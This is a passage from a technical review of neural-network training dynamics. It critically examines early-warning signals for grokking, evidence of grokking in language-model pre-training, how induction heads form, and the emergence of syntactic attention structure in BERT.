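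For a new task, nobody knows the critical dataset size in advance. Researchers can find it by training many networks on different amounts of data, or by measuring how efficient each circuit is, which requires identifying the circuits first. The theory also mainly predicts whether a network will generalise, not when.

### Large initial weights and fixed features

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the size of the initial weights. They propose that networks generalise well only when the overall size of their weights, the norm, lies in a certain range. A network that starts far above this range can fit its training data immediately, but generalises only after its weights have shrunk. If weight decay alone reduces the norm from w_0 at a rate γ, the norm after t steps is w_0·e^(−γt), and it reaches the critical value w_c after

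t = ln(w_0/w_c)/γ

steps. Halving the rate of decay would double the delay. This does give a date, provided that someone knows w_c.

Shrinking weights do not explain every case. In all eight of Golwala's main runs, the network generalised before the weight norm fell below 75% of its earlier value, on average 450 steps before. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that the norm grew and then levelled off before grokking. Some of their checkpoints had nearly the same norm but very different test accuracy.

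*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking by changes in the network's features instead. In "lazy" training, the network fits the data by recombining the features it started with, which hardly change. In "rich" training, it learns new ones. In this account, a network groks when it first fits the training set lazily, with features that suit the task poorly, and only later learns better ones. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes the first stage lazier, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data. Large initial weights have a similar effect, so the two accounts overlap.

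### Representation and read-out

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested whether features really stay fixed during the plateau. They write the network as

f(x) = W·φ(x),

where φ(x) is the representation, the vector of activations just before the final layer, and W is that layer's weights, the read-out. To judge the representation separately, they project it onto a random subspace of N dimensions and check whether a linear boundary can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is the smallest N at which this works at least half the time, so a lower value means that the classes are easier to separate.

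They measured it on modular addition, composition of permutations and sparse parity, with three seeds per setting. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had already completed 20% to 80% of its total fall on training inputs and 5% to 50% of its total fall on test inputs. The features were therefore improving throughout the plateau. This is evidence against a strict switch from fixed to learned features, although a gradual version of the theory could fit these results.

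The read-out behaved differently. Chou and colleagues measured how closely similarities between representations matched the labels, which shows how well an update to W would serve the task. During the plateau, the match was much better on training inputs than on test inputs. This gap peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100% and closed as grokking completed. It was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's results with refitted output layers also suggested that the read-out lags behind the representation. However, the gap closes along with the transition, and computing it requires labelled test data. Chou and colleagues call their measures diagnostic and set no warning threshold.

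They also re-examined a well-known example from *Omnigrok*, in which a network groks on images of handwritten digits. The experimenters had produced the delay by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and using 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Early training in this set-up made the representation worse, and the delay vanished under standard training. Some reported cases of grokking may therefore show a network recovering from damage to its representation early in training.

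### Curvature of the loss landscape

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a signal based on the order of training steps. Take two random batches of training data, A and B. Starting from the same weights, take one step on A and then one on B, which gives weights θ_AB. Then start again and take the steps in the opposite order, which gives θ_BA. The commutator defect is

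D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η·g_A‖·‖η·g_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point and η is the step size. If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference and D would be zero. For small steps, D is approximately

‖H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖·‖g_B‖),

where H_A and H_B describe the curvature, or how quickly each gradient changes as the weights move. The top of this fraction is proportional to the size of the gradients and the bottom to its square. If both gradients halve while the curvature stays the same, D doubles. Gradients tend to shrink once a network has fitted its training data, so a rise in D need not mean that the curvature has increased.

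Xu tested the signal on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other task, a network trained on only 50 strings of brackets reports how deeply nested each position in a string is. The warning rule requires D to exceed both 20 and ten times its initial level. Xu had used the same rule in earlier work on modular arithmetic, so it was not tailored to these runs.

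The defect crossed the threshold before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalised. It also did so in all 15 such bracket runs in the per-run results, though Xu elsewhere counts 14. The lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps. But runs with the same settings and the same warning time could generalise at very different times:

| Task | Learning rate | Step at which D crosses the threshold | Step at which the network groks |
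|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |

Xu nevertheless suggests that generalisation follows within a predictable window. For SCAN, the fitted relationship is

lead time = 0.149·(grokking step)^1.18,

with an R² of 0.99. A close fit is unsurprising, because the lead time is the grokking step minus the warning step, and most warnings come early. The formula also breaks down for the slowest run. That network grokked at step 115,000, and the formula gives it a lead of about 140,000 steps, longer than the run itself.

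The lead also depends on what counts as grokking. In the three bracket runs above, the average lead is about 4,700 steps if grokking means holding 98% test accuracy over three evaluations in a row, but only 800 steps if it means reaching 95% once.

### How many directions the representation uses

Two other signals measure how widely a network's representations spread. Researchers collect representations for many inputs and find the perpendicular directions along which they vary. If λ_k is the variance along direction k and p_k is its share of the total, the normalised spectral entropy that Truong and colleagues use is

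H = −(Σ p_k·log p_k) / log d,

where d is the number of dimensions. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, uses the effective dimensionality, which is

D_eff = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k².

With four equal variances, H is 1 and D_eff is 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, H falls to 0.68 and D_eff to 1.9.

Truong and colleagues trained ten one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, which took an average of 14,360 steps to grok. They report that H falls below a critical value of 0.609 before every network generalises, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. However, 0.609 is the average value of H at grokking, so they could only calculate it afterwards. Individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks generalised before H had fallen below 0.609. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which detects a fall in H of more than 0.05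 within a short window. On permutation composition, that rule gave a warning before grokking in only five of ten runs.

They also fitted a formula for the number of steps remaining:

remaining steps = 245,000·(H − 0.609)^1.65.

At H = 0.70, this gives about 4,700 steps, but the 95% interval extends roughly 6,000 steps either way. They highlight an average error of 4.1%, but this applies to forecasts made one step before grokking, when a forecast is of little use. They also report a warning time of about 12,000 steps, but they count it from when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true date, which someone watching the run would not be able to recognise at the time.

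In Kazanskii's results from July 2026, the timing of the collapse in effective dimensionality depends heavily on how collapse is defined. According to the main account, effective dimensionality in an MLP trained on modular addition stayed high for most of training and then dropped sharply near the grokking transition. But Kazanskii also dates the collapse to when the deepest layer's dimensionality first falls below half its initial value. That happened at step 19,100 on average, while grokking came at step 283,400. The early fall comes long before grokking but doesn't indicate when grokking will happen, and the later drop comes too close to the transition to give much warning.

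### Separation between classes

Golwala's signal, the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), measures whether inputs with the same answer have similar representations. If μ_c is the average representation of class c, then

ILDR = (average of ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖² over pairs of classes) / (average of ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖² within classes).

The ratio rises as classes move apart or become more compact. Golwala computes it only on held-out inputs, so memorising the training set cannot raise it directly. A warning occurs when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold using one preliminary seed and kept it fixed, so the later runs are a fairer test than the runs used to set the entropy threshold.

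In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the warning came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, with an average lead of 950. In a single run on permutation composition, the lead was 14,800 steps. With plenty of data (40% of the pairs in the training set), the network had already generalised by step 3,000, when the method takes its baseline, and the warning came 500 steps late.

In the main task, the ratio seems to rise at about the time generalisation begins. In five further runs, Golwala found that test accuracy 200 steps after the warning was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% by chance. ILDR requires labelled held-out data, so anyone who can compute it can also track test accuracy, and a rule such as "accuracy has passed 5%" might give a similar warning. Golwala compares ILDR with the weight norm and a gradient-based signal, but not with this simpler rule.

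### Runs that never generalise

Xu reports "no false positives" among six control networks trained without weight decay, none of which grokked. But a false positive would be a control in which the defect crossed its threshold, and we can't tell whether that happened from the absence of grokking. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, well past the tenfold growth that forms part of the rule. The new per-run results also leave out the two main runs that failed to generalise.

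Truong and colleagues report a clear false alarm. They trained an MLP on addition modulo 41, and its spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below their threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. The representation had become concentrated in a few directions, but those directions were almost unrelated to the Fourier waves that solve the task. They conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary but not sufficient for grokking in their setting.

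Kazanskii had runs that could have been used to test for false alarms. Ten narrower MLPs failed to grok within 500,000 steps, but the paper doesn't give their collapse times, and its comparison of collapse with grokking excludes the one standard-width run that failed. Golwala had only two failed runs, and both had their learning rate cut after the warning. None of these papers gives a false-alarm rate across a reasonable number of runs without intervention, so nobody can yet say how likely a network is to generalise once a signal has moved.

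### Changing the signal during training

Interventions could show whether a signal tracks something that grokking depends on. Kazanskii's is the most direct. It adds a penalty on all variance outside the d* largest directions:

penalty = Σ λ_k for k > d*.

With this penalty, MLPs learned modular addition in an average of about 7,000 steps instead of 362,000, counting failed runs as 500,000 steps, the limit. But the comparison networks used a weight decay of only 0.1, and raising it to 1 cut their average to 27,200 steps without the penalty. In transformers, the penalty halved the time at the standard width. At two larger widths, all ten networks grokked without the penalty, but with it only two of five grokked at one width and one of five at the other. A more compact representation can therefore help or hinder, depending on the network.

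Truong and colleagues instead blended every representation with 10% of another example's at each step, which kept entropy from falling and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. The delay grew to about 8,300 steps when they also kept the weight norm on its usual course, so a change in norm cannot explain it. But blending also gives the read-out partly wrong information, which could slow learning by itself. They acknowledge such side effects and avoid calling the evidence fully causal.

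In Xu's experiments, a single push to the weights in a direction that raises the defect roughly halved the time to grok on brackets, prevented grokking on SCAN within the training budget, and had no effect on modular arithmetic. Suppressing gradient components outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, but slower learning is to be expected because this also removes part of the ordinary training signal.

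Golwala changed the learning rate or weight decay at the time of the ILDR warning. Cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average. This confirms that weight decay affects grokking, but it doesn't test ILDR, because Golwala didn't make the same change at any other time.

### Does grokking occur in language model pre-training?

All these experiments used small networks on artificial tasks. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) claim that grokking also occurs in OLMoE, a language model from Ai2 with seven billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Li and colleagues identified training texts on which the model's loss had levelled off, which happened at different times for different groups of texts. The model's performance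 on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge continued to improve afterwards.

They also recorded each text's pathway, the sequence of experts that the router chose from layer to layer. After the loss levelled off, pathways became more similar across texts and simpler within each text. Both changes tracked improvement on the tests. Computing them requires only training data, so Li and colleagues propose using them to monitor generalisation without a test set.

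Truong and colleagues more cautiously call these dynamics "grokking-like", with good reason. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had processed every training pair about 10,000 times before it generalised, whereas OLMoE processed most of its text about once. A model's loss on a text it processes for the first time already measures generalisation, so pre-training has no overall stage at which training performance is perfect and performance on new text is poor. A low, stable loss on one text may mean only that the text is easy to predict.

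OLMoE also keeps training on new data, whereas a grokking experiment uses a fixed training set, so a late improvement there must come from a change in how the network handles the same examples. If OLMoE gets better at mathematics after its loss on some mathematical texts has levelled off, it may have learned from other texts in the meantime. The link with pathways is also open to doubt, since any two quantities that drift steadily over a single run will appear related.

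Weight decay is also much weaker in pre-training. Truong and colleagues used a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, which together shrink every weight by 0.1% per step. Common values for a language model are 0.1 and 0.0003, which give 0.003%. If weight decay drives the switch between circuits, the switch could take far longer in pre-training, although pre-training also lasts for many more steps.

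Finally, a language model learns many skills at once, so some could grok without a visible jump in the average. To find such a case, researchers would need to isolate one skill and the examples that teach it, and have a separate test for it. Truong and colleagues suggest measuring spectral entropy in Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but neither they nor Xu has yet tried their signals on a language model.

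## Induction heads: how copying from context appears in language models

Researchers can isolate a language model's ability to copy from earlier in the text and test it separately. The circuit behind this ability needs only two attention heads, and it forms early in pre-training, quickly enough to visibly change the overall loss curve. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied this transition in 34 transformers and argued that the circuit may account for most of what language models learn from their context.

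### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query, computed from the current token's vector, with a key for every token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position.

Suppose a model has to continue the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. C followed B last time, so C is a good guess. But to find C, an attention head needs information about which token came before C, and C's own identity does not provide it. Two heads in different layers solve this problem together.

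1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it, and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The vector at position 3 now represents both "this is C" and "B came before".
2. At position 5, the induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, B, and matches it against the "came before" part of the earlier vectors. Only position 3 matches.
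3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at position 3, which raises the logit for C.

An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because the vectors its heads compare contain no information about neighbouring tokens. With two layers, the rule works for any A, B and C, including combinations that never occurred in training.

Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and must raise that token's logit. Its prefix-matching score is the average attention weight it puts on the correct position. For example, if a head gives the correct positions weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 over three repeated tokens, it scores 0.8.

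This test depends only on behaviour, so heads that work differently can pass it. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the later head attends to the token after it. The simple description is also incomplete. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports replacing the attention scores of individual heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss that removing the previous-token head would have added. For the induction head, matching on one token recovered only about 65%, and matching on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

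Some induction heads also do more than literal copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that should come next. Another head handled lists that labelled each line by the types of words in it, such as 1 for a month and a fruit, and 2 for a colour and an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, even when the words were different. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to more general learning from context, though the examples cover only a few tasks.

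### The transition early in pre-training

To measure learning from context as a whole, Olsson and colleagues use the in-context learning score:

score = (average loss on the 500th token) − (average loss on the 50th token).

If a model's average loss is 3.2 on the 50th token of a text and 2.8 on the 500th, the score is −0.4. This means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average. A more negative score means the extra context helps more.

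Early in training, the improvement between the two positions was less than 0.15. It grew to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. In the small models trained specially for the study, the change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed over the same period, and the loss curve showed a small bump, the only place where the loss began to fall faster instead of more slowly. The one-layer models formed no induction heads, showed no bump and never gained much from a longer context. The local learning coefficient, a measure of how simple a model's current solution is, also changes during this transition.

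Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions before and after the transition on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, and found the changes that copying would produce. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language modelling would not explain why the models got worse where copying gives the wrong answer.

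Even so, the heads and the score could change together because both depend on something else. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn a general ability to combine heads from different layers at this point. That would make induction heads and many other circuits possible, and some of those circuits might contribute more to the score than induction heads do.

### Changing when the circuit can form

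To test whether the timing was a coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit no longer needed two layers. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key for position j becomes

σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_(j−1),

where k_j is the ordinary key and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. When σ(α) is close to 0, the key at each position describes the token before it. In the sequence A B C A B, the key at position 3 then says B, so a single head can match the current B and copy C without help from a previous-token head.

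With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the improvement and two-layer models showed it earlier than they did without them, as expected if induction heads cause it. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement in two-layer models might still have occurred at the original time.

The comparison models used the same data in the same order and the same training schedule, so the data and schedule cannot explain the timing by themselves. Any effect they had would have appeared at the same point in both kinds of model. Learning-rate warm-up would otherwise be a plausible explanation in the small models, because it lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens and overlapped with the transition. The experiment shows that making the circuit easier to form makes the score jump earlier, which measurements on ordinary checkpoints could not show. It does not isolate induction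 heads completely, because smeared keys give every head access to the previous token and could make other mechanisms easier to learn too.

Ablations give more direct evidence about the finished circuit. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads one at a time showed that they provided almost all of the in-context learning, from the start of the transition to the end of training. In small models with MLPs, removing a head can also disrupt the MLPs that use its output, so Olsson and colleagues treat those results as only suggestive of how much induction heads contribute to the improvement.

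### How much weaker the evidence is for large models

Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they ran the smeared-key experiments only on models with one and two layers. They rate their own evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
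| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The correlation is also less precise in large models. The small models had 200 checkpoints, about 50 million tokens apart, while the large ones had only 14 or 15, mostly at doubling intervals. In the large models that kept the same number of tokens per step, checkpoints came at 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls within the period from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The heads and the score could have changed a billion tokens apart, in either order, without the checkpoints showing it.

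The score also misses differences between models. After the transition, it is almost the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model is far better at using its context for many tasks. The larger model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which come before the range the score measures. A constant score therefore cannot show that the same mechanism operates in both models, or throughout the training of either one.

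### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why the circuit appears suddenly. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label, which showed the same character as one of the first two. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label.

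At first, the network learned only that the answer was one of the two labels in its context, and its accuracy stayed at about 50%. Then its loss fell abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99%. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions were additive. Accuracy was still about 98% when only the strongest head was kept, or when only that head was removed. Removing any other single head made almost no difference, so ordinary ablation, which removes one head at a time, would have made the other heads appear to do nothing.

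The number of heads does not explain the sudden change, though. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head active, it eventually learned the task whichever head they chose. The loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly each time, so the drop had to come from something within a single copy of the circuit. The extra heads made learning faster.

Their explanation is that the circuit's parts depend on each other, which a toy model illustrates. Suppose training adjusts three numbers a, b and c to bring their product to 1, with the loss

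L = ½(1 − abc)².

Under gradient descent, a changes at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

If b and c are both 0.1, a grows at about a hundredth of the rate it would if both were 1. Each of the three numbers grows slowly while the other two are small, then speeds up as the others grow. Barak and colleagues' idealised parity network had the same kind of growth. The table below shows the loss when every trained number starts at 0.1 and any fixed numbers equal 1.

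| Training time | All three learn | c is fixed | b and c are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.433 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.492 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With b and c fixed, the loss falls fastest at the start, with no plateau. The sudden drop appears only when at least two numbers must be learned together.

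Singh and colleagues applied this idea to the real circuit by "clamping" parts of it. They made one part behave perfectly from the first step of training and observed how the rest learned. To clamp the matching step, for example, they forced the induction head to put all its attention on the correct label. They clamped activations instead of weights because weights from a network with a different seed put the information in directions that the new second layer was not set up to use.

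| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
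| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth from the start |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |

They conclude that the transition comes mainly from three interacting sub-circuits, which handle the previous token, the match and the copying. Earlier explanations had focused on the previous-token head and the match, and had often treated copying as easy. Experiments that changed the data supported treating matching and copying as separate. More types of image made matching slower to learn but had little effect on copying, while more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the formation of the full circuit.

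Clamping also reveals a limitation of progress measures computed on ordinary checkpoints. In the toy model, a researcher could track a by setting b and c to 1 at each checkpoint and computing the loss. This loss falls by about 21% by time 5, when the actual loss has fallen by less than 2%, so it would give some warning. But it still falls fastest near the end, because b and c slowed a's learning during the training that produced each checkpoint. Singh and colleagues found the same in the real network. Such a measure can change before the behaviour does, but it doesn't show how quickly that part would learn by itself. Finding that out requires training the network again with the other parts clamped, which researchers can do only if they already know the circuit.

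A simpler strategy can also delay the circuit. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences that each had their own transition probabilities between symbols. After A B A B A, for example, overall counts favour A, which has appeared three times to B's two, but only B has followed A. The models first learned to use the overall counts, then switched rapidly to the induction strategy of counting what had followed the current symbol. Further experiments and theory suggested that the simpler strategy had delayed the induction strategy.

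### Predicting when induction heads will form

Aoyama and colleagues tried to predict the transition from settings that researchers choose before training. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters and varied the batch size B, the number of sequences per update, and the context size C, the number of tokens per sequence. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the best prefix-matching score of any head over training, and took the end of the first segment as the start of the transition. Their formula for the number of updates before this point is

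U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62), with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000.

Each update processes B·C tokens, so the number of tokens is

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the number of updates before the transition by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. This helps explain why earlier studies placed the transition at such different points in training. For models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, adding parameter count to the formula did not improve it.

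Across 35 models, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens before the transition began had a correlation of 0.986. However, the formula had been fitted to all 35, including six Pythia models. In a better test, Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted when the transition would begin in the other seven, with an R² of 0.77 to 0.93. When they repeated six combinations of batch and context size with two more seeds, the transition began at a similar point in training each time.

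These held-out models still came from the same experiments. The six Pythia models also shared one batch size and one context size, so they are a weak test of whether the two exponents hold in larger models. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained provide a rough outside check. They had a context of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per update, which implies a batch of about 128 sequences. For these values, the formula predicts that the transition starts at about 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues observed it at roughly 1 to 3 billion. Some of the gap could come from the two studies' different ways of dating the transition, or from the older study's longer context and slower learning-rate warm-up. Still, the formula may not work well for training set-ups unlike the ones it was based on.

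This forecast can be made without inspecting the model, but it predicts when the circuit forms, not what the model will do afterwards. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted separate formulas for behaviour. At the Pythia settings, these predict that the average rank of the correct token begins to improve at about update 320, the prefix-matching score rises at about update 410, and copying accuracy rises at about update 450. All three fall between consecutive Pythia checkpoints at updates 256 and 512, so the checkpoints could not confirm the order.

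The data determine whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues describe the data by two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A after some pair A B has appeared. Reliability is how often B follows again when A returns. They trained 60 models on artificial text with different values of each, and fitted a boundary above which induction heads form:

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378).

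For induction heads to form, copying has to be right about 20% of the time when half of all tokens offer a chance to copy, and about 89% of the time when only 1% do. How often copying is right matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. Heads formed when 10% of tokens offered a chance to copy and copying was right 30% of the time, but not when the two values were swapped, although 3% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

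The other properties of the data mattered mainly near this boundary. In fully synthetic data with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the tokens fell into categories with similar successors and a few tokens were much more common than the rest, as in natural language. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with very frequent and reliable repetition. Other measures showed some induction-like behaviour in those models, so whether they contain induction heads depends partly on the definition used.

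### What happens to the circuit later

An induction head may change function later in training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. They found that models rely mainly on these heads, rather than induction heads, to learn tasks from a few examples. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads earlier in training.

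This does not directly contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much a longer context reduces the loss on ordinary text. Copying names and phrases can account for much of that reduction without explaining how a model works out a new task from examples. If an induction head turns into a function-vector head, however, its prefix-matching score may fall while the model gets better at learning from examples. A researcher who monitored only that score might then conclude that the ability was disappearing.

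In-context learning can also fade when training continues for long enough. Singh and others reported this in 2023, and it partly motivated the clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues. The fading occurred in synthetic settings where more than one strategy could solve the task, so a network could come to rely on information stored in its weights instead of the examples in its context. Random labels ruled out that alternative in the clamping experiments, so those experiments cannot explain the fading. The in-context learning score also cannot show whether particular skills fade in a similar way in language models, because it averages over all text.

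## Grammar and factual recall: internal structure that comes before the skill

Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning appear so close together in training that the checkpoints of large models don't show which comes first. The order is easier to see for judging grammar, recalling facts from training, and using facts stated in the prompt. For each of these skills, researchers found an internal structure forming while tests still showed little or none of the skill. For grammar and factual recall, they also intervened during training to test whether the structure mattered.

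### Attention heads that follow grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a masked language model. BERT fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides, rather than predicting the next token.

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which every word except one depends on another word, its parent. In "small birds build nests", "small" depends on "birds", while "birds" and "nests" depend on "build". Earlier work found that some of BERT's attention heads each specialise in one such relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

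To measure it, they let each head guess the parent of each word. If α_ij is the head's attention weight from word i to word j, its guess for word i is the word j with the highest value of

max(α_ij, α_ji).

For each type of relation, they then select the head that most often identifies the correct parent. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all words whose parent the selected heads identify correctly. If the best head for adjectives is correct for 80 of 100 adjectives, and the best head for objects is correct for 30 of 50 objects, the UAS over these words is 110/150, or 73%. This method trains no new weights, so a high score cannot come from a probe that has learned the grammar itself.

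To test grammatical skill, they used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is right when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so random guessing would be right half the time.

They date each change by its break, the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

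where f is the measure and Δ a fixed number of steps. Suppose accuracy is 0.52, 0.53, 0.63 and 0.70 at steps 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000. With Δ = 5,000, the expression is 0.09 at step 20,000 and −0.03 at step 25,000, so the break is at step 20,000, where the rise begins. Finding the largest value requires the whole curve, which makes this a retrospective measure.

In all three of Chen and colleagues' runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, or roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. UAS rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy rose sharply later in the drop, so grammatical skill followed the structure by less than about 10,000 steps. Both rises stayed sharp when the researchers replaced the two accuracy scores with continuous ones, such as the relative probability of the acceptable sentence.

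Comparing finished models would not have revealed this link, because UAS did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds. The correlation may be absent because the structure only has to reach a certain level, after which more of it does not improve accuracy.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To test whether grammatical skill depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

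L = L_MLM + λ·Σ γ(i, j).

L_MLM is the ordinary loss, and the sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words. For each pair (i, j), γ is the sum of the largest attention weight any head gives from i to j and the largest any head gives from j to i. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The averages over three seeds were as follows.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
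|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither UAS nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear break. The suppressed models' weaker grammar does not seem to be just a side effect of their being worse models overall. After 300,000 steps, they had almost the same loss as the ordinary models had after 100,000, but their BLiMP accuracy was 0.62 instead of 0.74. The promoted models had by far the highest loss, yet their grammar was as good as the ordinary models'.

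Chen and colleagues also delayed the structure by suppressing it for different lengths of time. The jump in grammatical skill consistently came after the jump in structure, even when the structure formed later. The order of events is therefore better tested here than in the other cases in this section. They conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical skill, which is a little too strong, since the suppressed models still did better than chance. The penalty used to suppress the structure also discourages attention between linked words when that attention serves other purposes, and Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with the structure.

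The structure also competes with another way of filling gaps. In the suppressed models, the loss began falling quickly at about step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. These models seemed to rely more on distant words and less on the words next to the gap. Removing the penalty before this point allowed the structure to form, sometimes sooner and more strongly than usual. Removing it well afterwards did not restore the sharp rise in UAS, and removing it during the change produced the worst models. The benefit of suppressing the structure for the first 3,000 steps was no longer statistically significant by step 300,000.

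UAS is therefore a reasonable early sign of grammatical skill but a poor predictor of the model's overall performance, because the promoted models acquired the structure early but ended with much higher losses.

### Synthetic biographies and the factual plateau

Barez and colleagues report that language models generally acquire linguistic knowledge early and quickly, while factual knowledge accumulates slowly. It is difficult to determine when a model learns a particular fact from ordinary text, because the fact may appear many times in many forms. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues avoided this problem in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) by using invented facts.

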